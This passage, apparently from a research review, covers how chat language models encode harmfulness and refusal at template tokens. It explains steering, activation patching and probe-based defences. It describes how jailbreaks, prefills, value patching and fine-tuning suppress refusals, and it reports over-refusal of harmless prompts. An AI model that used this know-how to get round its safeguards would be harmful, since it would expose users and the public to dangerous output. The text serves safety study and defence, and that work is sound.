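In Llama 3, the fifth-to-last token is the end-of-turn marker, so the signal is already strong there, before the model reads the assistant header. Later work still uses these positions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B and at the fifth-to-last in Llama 3.1 8B.

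These results do not establish that refusal is represented on the template, because Arditi and colleagues searched only the post-instruction tokens. *COSMIC* (2025) uses the last five of these tokens because activations there contain less about the particular concepts in the request and match the computation that prepares the first reply token. Both are good reasons for someone who wants a clean refusal direction, but they rest on an assumption about where refusal is represented.

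The meaning of the direction is also ambiguous because the models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two groups could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and say the direction might instead represent "harm" or "danger".

### Refusal without the post-instruction tokens

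Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compare two positions whose activations can both reflect the whole request. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, a content token. The second is the last post-instruction token, from which the model predicts its reply. These are positions 6 and 11 in the short Llama 3 exchange in the first section.

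They first deleted the post-instruction tokens from prompts in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so that the model had to start its reply right after the user's last word. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Model | Refusals with post-instruction tokens | Refusals without them | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
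| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 37.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 16.7 |

Refusal rates fall in all three models, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed the post-instruction tokens. They also see the result as support for the hypothesis that safety behaviour is anchored in the template. But even Llama 3, the most affected model, still refuses about six in ten of these requests.

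The activation on the last word of the request is the same whether or not template tokens follow it. When the post-instruction tokens are removed, the model predicts its first reply token from that word, and it still refuses in most cases. The activations on the request must therefore already contain enough information to produce a refusal. The post-instruction tokens make refusal more reliable, but these three models can refuse without them.

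The drop is harder to interpret than the refusals that remain, because some of it may come from the unfamiliar format, as in the similar test in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, Llama 2's replies read like the opening of the requested document, so the model could have partly reverted to continuing text as a base model would. Measuring how often the models still answer harmless requests properly without the tokens would show how much of the drop is a general loss of chat behaviour.

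### How prompts cluster at the two positions

To find out whether each position represents harmfulness or refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that the models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. Many of the harmless requests contain an alarming word with an innocent meaning. For example, Llama 3 refuses "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although strangling options is a trading strategy.

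They then computed two reference points for each layer and position: the average activation over refused harmful prompts and the average over accepted harmless prompts. The clustering score shows which reference point an activation h is closer to:

```
s(h) = cos( h, average of refused harmful prompts ) − cos( h, average of accepted harmless prompts )
```

If an activation has a cosine similarity of 0.62 to the refused harmful prompts and 0.50 to the accepted harmless ones, its score is the difference, 0.12, which groups it with the refused harmful prompts. A negative score would group it with the accepted harmless ones. Because the refused harmful prompts are both harmful and refused, comparing activations with these two groups doesn't show which property determines the score. Prompts that are harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused, can distinguish the two properties, and they gave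 opposite results at the two positions.

| Prompts | Last instruction token | Last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful prompts | closer to accepted harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless prompts | closer to refused harmful prompts |

Activations at the last instruction token group prompts by whether they are harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses them. By the last post-instruction token, the grouping is by refusal instead. This grouping by refusal appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

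Zhao and colleagues also tested every post-instruction token and the two tokens before the last instruction token, averaging the score over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mixed prompt sorted by harmfulness in all three models. Earlier tokens can't reflect the complete request, which may explain why harmfulness is less clear there.

These scores are averages over groups, and individual prompts vary. On Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues averaged each prompt's score over all layers at each position, which gave a harmfulness score and a refusal score. The two scores rise together for ordinary prompts. Refused harmless prompts have clearly low harmfulness scores. Many accepted harmful prompts still have positive harmfulness scores, but some do not.

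The first row of the table may compare partly different prompts at the two positions. According to the paper's appendix, Zhao and colleagues searched for accepted harmful prompts separately for each position, and found them more easily for the last instruction token because the models refuse less often without the post-instruction tokens. Scoring the same set of prompts at both positions would remove this doubt.

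### Steering along the two directions

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token. They define the refusal direction as the difference between the average activations for refused and accepted prompts at the last post-instruction token. They computed both mainly from refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones, so the main difference between the directions is the token at which they took the activations.

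The harmfulness and refusal directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. For comparison, new prompts that the model refuses have an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and prompts it accepts have an average of −0.14. The low similarity between the two directions is only weak evidence that they represent different concepts, because a model could represent the same concept in different directions at different tokens.

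Adding either direction to harmless requests can cause refusals. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94 percent at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100 percent. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Qwen2 and Llama 2. We can't tell from a refusal alone how the direction caused it. The model might represent the request as harmful and refuse for that reason, or the direction might produce the words of a refusal without changing how the model represents the request.

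The reply-inversion task separates these possibilities because an affirmative answer means the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model and recorded whether its answer changed.

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
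|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | add the harmfulness direction | shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | add the refusal direction | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | subtract the refusal direction | tends to become affirmative |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract the harmfulness direction | shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract the refusal direction | does not shift to "No" |

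On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction has roughly the same effect as subtracting the refusal direction. The two directions therefore appear to carry different signals, since adding either one should otherwise push the answer the same way. The prompt stays the same, so only the change to the activations can explain the different answers. The clustering result can't support this kind of causal claim because it only shows which activations occur with which prompts.

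Zhao and colleagues also applied the two interventions at different positions. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there in Qwen2, so they applied it to all input tokens, including the post-instruction tokens. The directions still differ when applied at the same positions, since the harmfulness direction changes the answer and the refusal direction does almost nothing. They have opposite effects only when the refusal direction is also applied to the tokens just before the reply, where it may simply make negative words more likely. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the refusal direction mainly represents surface-level signals of refusal.

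Some of the models answered the original request instead of the appended question, so Zhao and colleagues adapted the question's wording to each model. They expect larger models to respond to the question more reliably, but they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Harmfulness differs by type of harm

The harmfulness direction varies with the kind of harmful request. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of an annotated dataset. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those of the other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averages 0.89. The activations at the end of the instruction therefore vary more with the kind of harm than those at the end of the template do.

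They confirmed this by steering the model on requests about hate, harassment and violence in the reply-inversion task. They subtracted one category's harmfulness direction at a time and measured how often the answer became "No".

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Answers that became "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
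| Political campaigning | 32% |

A single averaged direction thus misses part of what the model represents. A harmfulness detector that uses a direction computed from one set of harms may therefore work badly on another.

The difference between positions also resembles a pattern among the crosscoder's refusal latents, some of which respond to one kind of objectionable message but not to another. But those latents have template shares of up to 60 percent, so information about the type of message is still present in the template tokens.

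### After attacks and fine-tuning

Disguising a harmful request or surrounding it with other text can sometimes get a model to accept it. Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness and refusal scores for three kinds of these attacks. Some persuasive rewordings lowered the harmfulness score below zero, so the model represented the request as harmless. The other two kinds generally lowered the refusal score, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. A model can therefore comply with a request even when its activations still represent the request as harmful.

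Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of these requests at the last instruction token hardly changed, however many examples were used. They infer that this kind of training mainly affects the style of the response and leaves the model's representation of harm in place.

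The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues computed a new direction at the last post-instruction token by comparing harmless requests with the harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding it still made the model refuse harmless requests, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Fine-tuning therefore separates harmfulness and refusal less cleanly than the reply-inversion task does, because both representations remained available but the model no longer turned them into a refusal.

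### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that reads the harmfulness score and so could catch requests that the model itself fails to refuse. It computes reference points from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, scores each new request at the last instruction token, averages the score over the layers, and labels the request harmful if the average is positive. It needs no second model, because the activations are available as soon as the chat model has read the request.

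Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Each table cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy and then Llama Guard's, in percent. The test prompts differ between columns because they chose prompts that each column's chat model had responded to wrongly.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
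|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an attack string added | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, persuasively reworded | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside an attack template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful and accepted without an attack | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

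Latent Guard is more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in three and equally accurate in one. Its largest advantage is on persuasively reworded requests, though it still misses more than half of them in Llama 2. These tests contain only prompts that the chat model got wrong, so they show whether the harmfulness representation adds information beyond the model's behaviour, but not how the detector would perform on ordinary traffic.

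It did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The Qwen2 version recognised 34.0 percent of the unsafe messages and the Llama 3 version 31.7 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for Llama Guard. Both were also more likely than Llama Guard to flag safe messages. The Llama 2 version recognised 72.7 percent of the unsafe messages but classified only 35.3 percent of the safe ones correctly, so it flagged most messages of both kinds.

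On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version at first recognised only 21.5 percent of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of the same type to the reference points, it recognised 94.1 percent, slightly more than Llama Guard's 92.4 percent. Detection of the other categories improved similarly. This agrees with the finding that harmfulness directions vary by category. These results cover only unsafe text, so we can't tell how many harmless messages the expanded detector would flag.

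### Tests on other models and settings

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) used Zhao and colleagues' token positions to study attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. At the last token of the user's message, harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as the conversation went on. The harmfulness direction was only weakly similar to a direction that separates successful from failed attacks at the end-of-turn marker.

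The second direction is a proxy for refusal, since an attack can fail for other reasons. Husieva and Alvarez also read it at the first template token after the message, whereas Zhao and colleagues read theirs at the last. Husieva and Alvarez do no steering, so their work extends the observation that the two signals differ to new models and settings but does not repeat the causal test.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated a version of that test. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33 percent of the model's judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B it first flipped 23 percent, but in a controlled run that also steered with random directions of the same length, it flipped none and pushed answers towards "safe". The study's causal evidence therefore comes from one model, and it is unclear whether the original steering results would survive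 the same control.

The same study includes GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its harmfulness direction at the instruction token has a cosine similarity of 0.16 with its refusal direction at a later token, close to the roughly 0.1 for Llama 2. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the instruction token, a standardised version of the similarity was 0.977, because the directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. It was 0.49 during the model's reasoning. These similarities depend heavily on the token and the prompts, so a low value does not by itself show that two concepts are separate.

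Giving a model tools can also change whether it refuses a request without changing how harmful the request is. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests in conversation and in a setting where they could call software tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1 percent of the requests in conversation and 9.6 percent when told to carry them out with tools. Part of the difference could come from scoring, because a language model judged the conversational replies, while the researchers checked for specific tool calls in the tool setting.

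Harmfulness remained easy to decode from the activations in both settings, but the model needed a much stronger harmfulness signal before it refused in the tool setting. Rodríguez and colleagues read these activations at the last template token, just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by refusal. That token must therefore still carry information about harmfulness in these models. The clustering score shows which property dominates at a position, while a decoder can also find a weaker one. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' claim that models "mainly" encode harmfulness at one position and refusal at the other, but not with a strict division between the two.

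### Objections to the separation

Zhao and colleagues took their refused harmless prompts from XSTest, a dataset of innocent requests written to contain alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) argues that such prompts make harm and refusal look more separate than they are. An earlier version of its analysis found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions on XSTest and took this to mean that refusal depends on a separate feature. A later experiment varied harmfulness and alarming words independently. Removing the alarming words from harmful prompts left refusal at 100 percent and the harmfulness score almost unchanged, at 0.98. Harmless prompts with alarming words had a harmfulness score of only 0.23, yet the model refused 59 percent of them. The paper concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and less on alarming words.

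This objection weakens the second row of the clustering table more than the first, since accepted harmful prompts do not come from XSTest. It also does not affect the reply-inversion task. Refusal can depend mainly on harmfulness and still have its own representation, just as a fire alarm depends on a smoke sensor but is a separate device. But the objection is a reason not to treat over-refusal as typical of how harmfulness and refusal relate.

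Over-refused prompts are also harder to place than the clustering result suggests. When projected onto the universal refusal direction in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, they lie among the prompts that the model does not refuse, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them on the refused side at the last post-instruction token. A direction that captures refusals of harmful requests well may therefore miss refusals with other causes.

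Other work questions whether refusal has a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals are more similar to one another than to those for requests that exceed the model's abilities or lack information. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. The differences between directions are compatible with the similarity of 0.89 in Qwen2, because that comparison covered only categories of harm.

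Probes need the same caution as cosine similarities. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines whether encoding a prompt prevents a model from representing the harm or only disrupts later processing. Refusal rates can't distinguish the two. The paper withdrew its attempt to answer the question with a probe because the evidence was only correlational, and reported the models' behaviour instead.

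### The refusal direction and the base model

The comparisons so far were made within chat models, so they do not show which of the two signals post-training added. Reblitz-Richardson examined this for refusal in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after post-training. He computed refusal directions in the base and chat models from the same kinds of requests. Their cosine similarity is 0.155, about twice his chance threshold of 0.070 but still low, so the chat model's refusal direction is mostly new. By contrast, a set of directions for moral content formed during pre-training, and supervised fine-tuning only rotated it by about 40 degrees.

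The activations also vary along fewer independent directions at the template token where the model turns from the request to its answer. Reblitz-Richardson estimated between 8.6 and 14.7 such directions there in the four models he tested, compared with more than 33 on content tokens in the three models for which he gives a figure. With so few directions, even unrelated ones often have a fairly high cosine similarity, so he judged each similarity against a baseline calculated for that position.

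Directly comparing activations before and after alignment training can easily miss the refusal direction. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) calculated the main direction in which training shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. That direction's similarity to the refusal direction was between 0.18 and 0.39, with or without controlling for the chat template. Subtracting the part of the shift that different kinds of prompt share raised the similarity to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. Most of the shift is therefore common to all prompts, and the refusal direction becomes visible only in the part specific to harmful prompts.

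## How information about the request reaches the template tokens

The post-instruction tokens are the same in every conversation, so any information in their activations about a particular request must have come from earlier positions through attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. That information includes the refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues found on the last post-instruction token.

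### What an attention head does

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head turns the activation at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the receiving position T with the keys at T and all earlier positions, and uses the results to decide how much of each value to bring to T:

```
score(T, i)  =  q_T · k_i / √d_head
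A(T, i)      =  exp( score(T, i) ) / Σ_{m ≤ T} exp( score(T, m) )
output(T)    =  ( Σ_{i ≤ T} A(T, i) · v_i ) · W_O
```

Here d_head is the length of the query, and W_O is a learned matrix that converts the result to the size of an activation. The weights A(T, i) are all positive and add up to one. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the activation at T.

Suppose the user writes "Summarise this article" and one attention head is computing its output at the end-of-turn marker that follows. The scores below are made up, and the example ignores the tokens before the message.

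| Position | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise" | 3 | 20.1 | 0.81 |
| "this" | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| "article" | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| end-of-turn marker | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The head's output at the marker is mostly the value vector of "Summarise". After the layer adds this output, the activation at the marker differs from what it would be after a request for a translation, even though the token is the same. In the next layer, the marker's key and value reflect the request for a summary, so heads at later positions can get this information from the marker without attending to "Summarise".

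Information about the request can therefore reach the last token of the assistant header by two routes. An attention head at that position can take it directly from the words of the request, or from an earlier template token that has already collected it. The indirect route needs at least two layers, one for each step. Both routes are available in every conversation, and training determines how much the model uses each.

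The tokens just before the reply are convenient places for the model to collect a summary of the request. They come after the whole request, and because they never vary, their queries in the early layers are nearly the same each time, so training can tune those queries to pick out the information a reply usually depends on. The model also has little else to compute there, since it doesn't have to work out what the tokens mean. The software stores the keys and values of all processed positions, so the model can compute the summary once and use it for every token of the reply. This account fits the evidence that models collect information at punctuation before any chat training.

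### The hypothesis of template-anchored safety

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in the post-instruction tokens when they decide whether to refuse. The paper calls this template-anchored safety alignment. If safety training teaches a model to base refusals on little besides this information, an attack can succeed by corrupting the information, even if the harmful request is still plainly present in the prompt.

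They tested six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request from a public benchmark with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

Leong and colleagues first measured where the last post-instruction token attends. For each head, they summed the attention weights on the request and on the post-instruction tokens separately, averaged each sum over prompts, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Across the six models, more heads strongly increased their attention to the template on harmful requests than strongly decreased it, and the reverse was true for attention to the request. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but on the role name "assistant" when the request was harmful.

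They also published average shifts for two of the models. The second column of the table includes the first.

| Model | First token of the prompt | All tokens before the request | Request | Post-instruction tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.150 | +0.153 | −0.178 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.0003 | +0.005 | −0.050 | +0.045 |

In Llama 3, the post-instruction tokens gain nine tenths of the attention that the request loses. In Llama 2 they gain about one seventh, and nearly all the rest goes to the first token. Leong and colleagues link this to attention sinks, a known pattern in which a head puts its weight on the first token and so retrieves almost nothing. They treat Llama 2 as a special case of their hypothesis. The Llama 2 results could equally mean that many heads stop working when the request is harmful, which is a different mechanism from a shift of attention to the template.

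### Which route carries the decision

Attention weights show where a head attends but not whether the information there changes the outcome. Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. As the model processed the last template token, after all the earlier tokens, they replaced value vectors from a harmful request's run with those from its harmless partner's run. They did this either at the positions of the request or at the post-instruction tokens before the last one.

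To score the effect they needed a quick estimate of whether the model would comply. They took the average last-layer activation at the final position over harmless prompts, subtracted the average over harmful prompts, and measured how far a new activation pointed along the difference. This score m told the two kinds of prompt apart with 98.7 percent accuracy. The normalised effect of a patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

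```
effect = ( m(harmful, patched) − m(harmful) ) / ( m(harmless) − m(harmful) )
```

For example, if a harmful prompt scores −40, its harmless partner scores 60, and patching raises the harmful prompt to 30, the effect is 70 / 100 = 0.7.

Leong and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and patched them cumulatively. Patching a few heads had a large effect at the template positions but little effect at the request positions. In most models, a wide gap between the two effects remained however many heads they patched. Separately, they copied whole activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones, one template position and layer at a time. The copies that contributed most to refusal were at positions before the last token, mainly in the middle layers. This matches the indirect route, in which an earlier template token collects the information and a later layer passes it on.

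The patching test covers only the last step of that route. When Leong and colleagues replaced the values at the words of the request, the template positions already held a summary of the original words, which the patch did not change. The small effect therefore means that the last token takes the result mostly from the template rather than directly from the words. The words may still play a large part in recognising harm, which is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the last instruction token sort prompts by harmfulness.

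The score m has the same ambiguity as the refusal direction, since it could reflect harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both.

### Replacing the template's information during a reply

Leong and colleagues then tested whether the effect carries over to full replies. Throughout the model's answer to a harmful request, they replaced the value vectors at the post-instruction positions, in a chosen share of heads, with those from a harmless prompt, leaving the request itself unchanged. They compared this with three known attacks that change only the prompt: a fixed role-play text, a method in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request, and automatically generated strings appended to it.

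On the HarmBench test set, the intervention made the models comply about as often as the specialised attacks did, and sometimes more often. The difference was greatest in the two Llama 3 models, which resist the other attacks fairly well. Leong and colleagues infer that safety that appears strong may depend on the shortcut. The intervention requires access to a model's internals, so it is useful for diagnosis, but a user of a chat service could not carry it out.

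One patched reply to a harmful request opened with "A simple math problem!" and then answered the real request. The replacement values evidently carried the other prompt's topic as well as its harmlessness. Patching therefore gives the model false information about the request in general, and compliance is one of several consequences.

This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found smaller effects when they deleted the post-instruction tokens. Deletion only removes the summary, whereas replacement leaves a summary that indicates a harmless request. A model could work fairly well without the template but still respond wrongly when the template carries a false summary.

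### What attacks change on the template

To connect this with ordinary attacks, Leong and colleagues trained a probe for harmfulness at every layer and template position of Llama 3 8B, and counted how often each probe classified an activation as harmful. Successful attacks lowered this rate at all template positions. At the last few positions, from the role name onwards, the rate for failed attacks was low in early layers and rose steeply in the middle layers to the level of an undisguised harmful request, while the rate for successful attacks rose only modestly.

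They conclude that successful attacks disrupt the gathering of harmfulness information on the template. The pattern could also partly reflect whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts cluster by refusal at the last of these positions, so a probe trained there on refused and accepted prompts may detect an approaching refusal as well as harm. Such a probe would show lower values for successful attacks almost by definition, because the model does not refuse them. Probes trained on harmful prompts that the model accepts would help to separate these explanations.

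A case study by Leong and colleagues, using a single pair of prompts, suggests that a token in the request can act like part of the template. They gave Gemma 2 2B a harmful and a harmless request that ended with the same quotation mark. Copying activations at the quotation mark between the two runs had a considerable effect in the middle layers, much as it did at the template tokens. They attribute this to models learning to store information on tokens with little meaning of their own.

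### Moving the safety check into the reply

Leong and colleagues suggest that a model would be more robust if it kept checking for harm while it writes. Probes from the middle layers of the template turned out to work fairly well on the first 50 tokens of replies, where they distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. This made a simple defence possible. At each reply token i, the method measures how far the activation points along the probe's direction d, and if the result exceeds a threshold λ, it adds more of that direction:

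```
h_i  ←  h_i + α · d     if  h_i · d > λ
h_i  ←  h_i             otherwise
```

The addition pushes the model towards a refusal. In both models tested, the probe came from the last post-instruction token, at layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and layer 23 in Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
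|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | fixed role-play text | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | generated strings | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | repeated rewording | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | fixed role-play text | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | generated strings | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | repeated rewording | 56.6 | 16.2 |

The reductions are large, but Leong and colleagues do not report how often the steered models refuse harmless requests, and a defence that made models refuse too often would also lower attack success rates. They call the method a proof of concept because the weights are unchanged and the model keeps whatever shortcut it learned. They also do not claim that every chat model has the weakness, and some developers may have reduced it by training on adversarial examples.

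### Re-inserting the assistant header during a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues described. If a user can write the first part of the reply, known as a prefill, 25 harmful tokens are enough to cut refusals from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent in many models. The paper's remedy is to insert the assistant header again in the middle of the reply, as though a new turn were about to start. Its definition of the header includes the end-of-turn marker in some formats, and in Gemma 2 the header is all five post-instruction tokens.

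The software has two versions. Both pause at regular intervals, make a temporary copy of the conversation and add the header to the copy.

- In the rethinking version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If they contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original text.
- In the probe version, the model writes nothing. A linear classifier reads the activation at one header token, usually the role name, at a middle layer, and the software stops the reply if the classifier detects harm.

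The header's tokens come after both the request and the harmful text, so attention heads at those positions can collect evidence from both through the mechanism described above. Chat training has also taught the model that a reply begins after these tokens, and refusals usually occur at the start of a reply.

### How clearly the header separates harmful replies

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers on about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful replies. They cut the replies to 500 tokens and sampled them every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 training examples. For each sample, they recorded one activation at a token of an inserted header and one at the last token of the reply itself.

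A two-dimensional projection of Llama 3.1 8B's layer 15 activations shows how the signal changes with depth, the number of reply tokens so far. At depth zero, right after the prompt, harmful and harmless cases overlapped. With more reply text, the header activations separated into distinct groups, while the activations at the last reply token became more mixed. A two-dimensional projection can hide a separation that exists in the full activations, so the overlap at depth zero does not prove that the information is missing there.

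The classifiers use full activations. Those using activations from the header classified more than 99.5 percent of held-out samples correctly and did consistently better than those using the last reply token, across all the model families. Always answering "harmless" would be right about two thirds of the time on these data. Zhang and colleagues also varied the inserted token in Llama 3.1 8B. The role name often gave the best result, and any special token from the header was far better than a line break. An inserted line break also comes after the whole text, so position alone does not explain the header's advantage.

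The near-perfect accuracy may be partly due to the classifier learning the style of the model that wrote the harmful examples. According to the paper's appendix, Zhang and colleagues deliberately misaligned a GPT model and used it to write both the harmful training replies and the harmful prefills for their main test. The header's advantage over the last reply token is harder to explain by style, since both classifiers were given the same replies, although a position that gathers information from the whole text would also be better at detecting style.

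An inspection with a sparse dictionary gives similar evidence. For one harmful prompt in a Gemma 2 chat model, latents that Zhang and colleagues associate with refusal were nearly inactive throughout the harmful text and became strongly active on the inserted header, mainly at the role name and the line break after it. The dictionary came from the base model, so these latents describe something the base model can also represent. Chat training may therefore have changed where this refusal information appears more than the information itself, though one prompt is weak evidence for that.

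### Results and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The probe version needs access to activations, so only the rethinking version applies to Claude. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which Gemma 2 9B refused or the check stopped its reply after a harmful prefill of 500 tokens. The second row shows the remedy Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment, which is to train a model on harmful answers that turn into refusals.

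| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Training on refusals in mid-reply | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B, a separate classifier | 94.6 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| Inserted header, rethinking | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Inserted header, probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

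The probe stayed close to 100 percent in every model, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25 percent after 100 harmful tokens, and the rethinking version brought it back above 95 percent even after 500. The rethinking version depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse, and it did worse on the DeepSeek model. The probe did not do worse there, so that model's activations distinguished harmful text even when its replies did not reject it.

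Adversarial prompts test the probe without relying on the misaligned GPT model, because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. When the probe checked every 25 tokens, the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma 2 9B fell from over 50 percent to 2 percent. However, these attacks are designed to make a model comply. A prompt optimised to make the header's activation look harmless would be a harder test.

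The probe raised few false alarms. On XSTest, a set of innocent requests with alarming words, it stopped 0.4 percent of Gemma's replies, compared with 6.2 percent for the rethinking version and 20.6 percent for asking the model about its own reply. These figures exclude Gemma's own refusals, which would still occur on 14.0 percent of the same requests.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models. Gemma's mid-reply refusal training lost most of its effect after 50 steps on ordinary instructions, and refusals after a 100-token prefill fell from 90 to 10 percent. The probe still detected more than 99 percent after 1,000 such steps, and about 90 percent after fine-tuning on harmful data. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that representations of harmfulness survive fine-tuning that removes refusals.

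Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory at any reply length, because the copy reuses the keys and values already stored for the conversation. A separate classifier of similar size has to process the whole text again, which takes almost 500 milliseconds and uses 938 megabytes of memory for a reply of 10,000 tokens. A few harmful tokens can still reach the user between two checks.

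### Whether both conclusions can be right

Leong and colleagues want future training to reduce the model's dependence on the template, whereas Zhang and colleagues want to use the template more. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. Leong and colleagues examine the template once, before the reply, when an attack on the prompt can distort the information the template tokens collect. Zhang and colleagues insert a fresh header after the model has written harmful text. An attack on the prompt does not make that text less harmful, and the header can draw on hundreds of tokens of it. The two groups overlap at depth zero, where Zhang and colleagues' account is consistent with the claim that a single early judgement is fragile.

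The two studies differ on whether the words of a reply are a good place to detect harm. Leong and colleagues' probes worked fairly well there, while Zhang and colleagues found the last reply token a poor source. The comparisons were not equally difficult. Leong and colleagues contrasted harmful answers to attack prompts with ordinary answers to ordinary requests, across 50 tokens. Zhang and colleagues took many of their harmless examples from a dataset built around jailbreaks and continued to 500 tokens. Running both kinds of probe on the same replies would settle the question.

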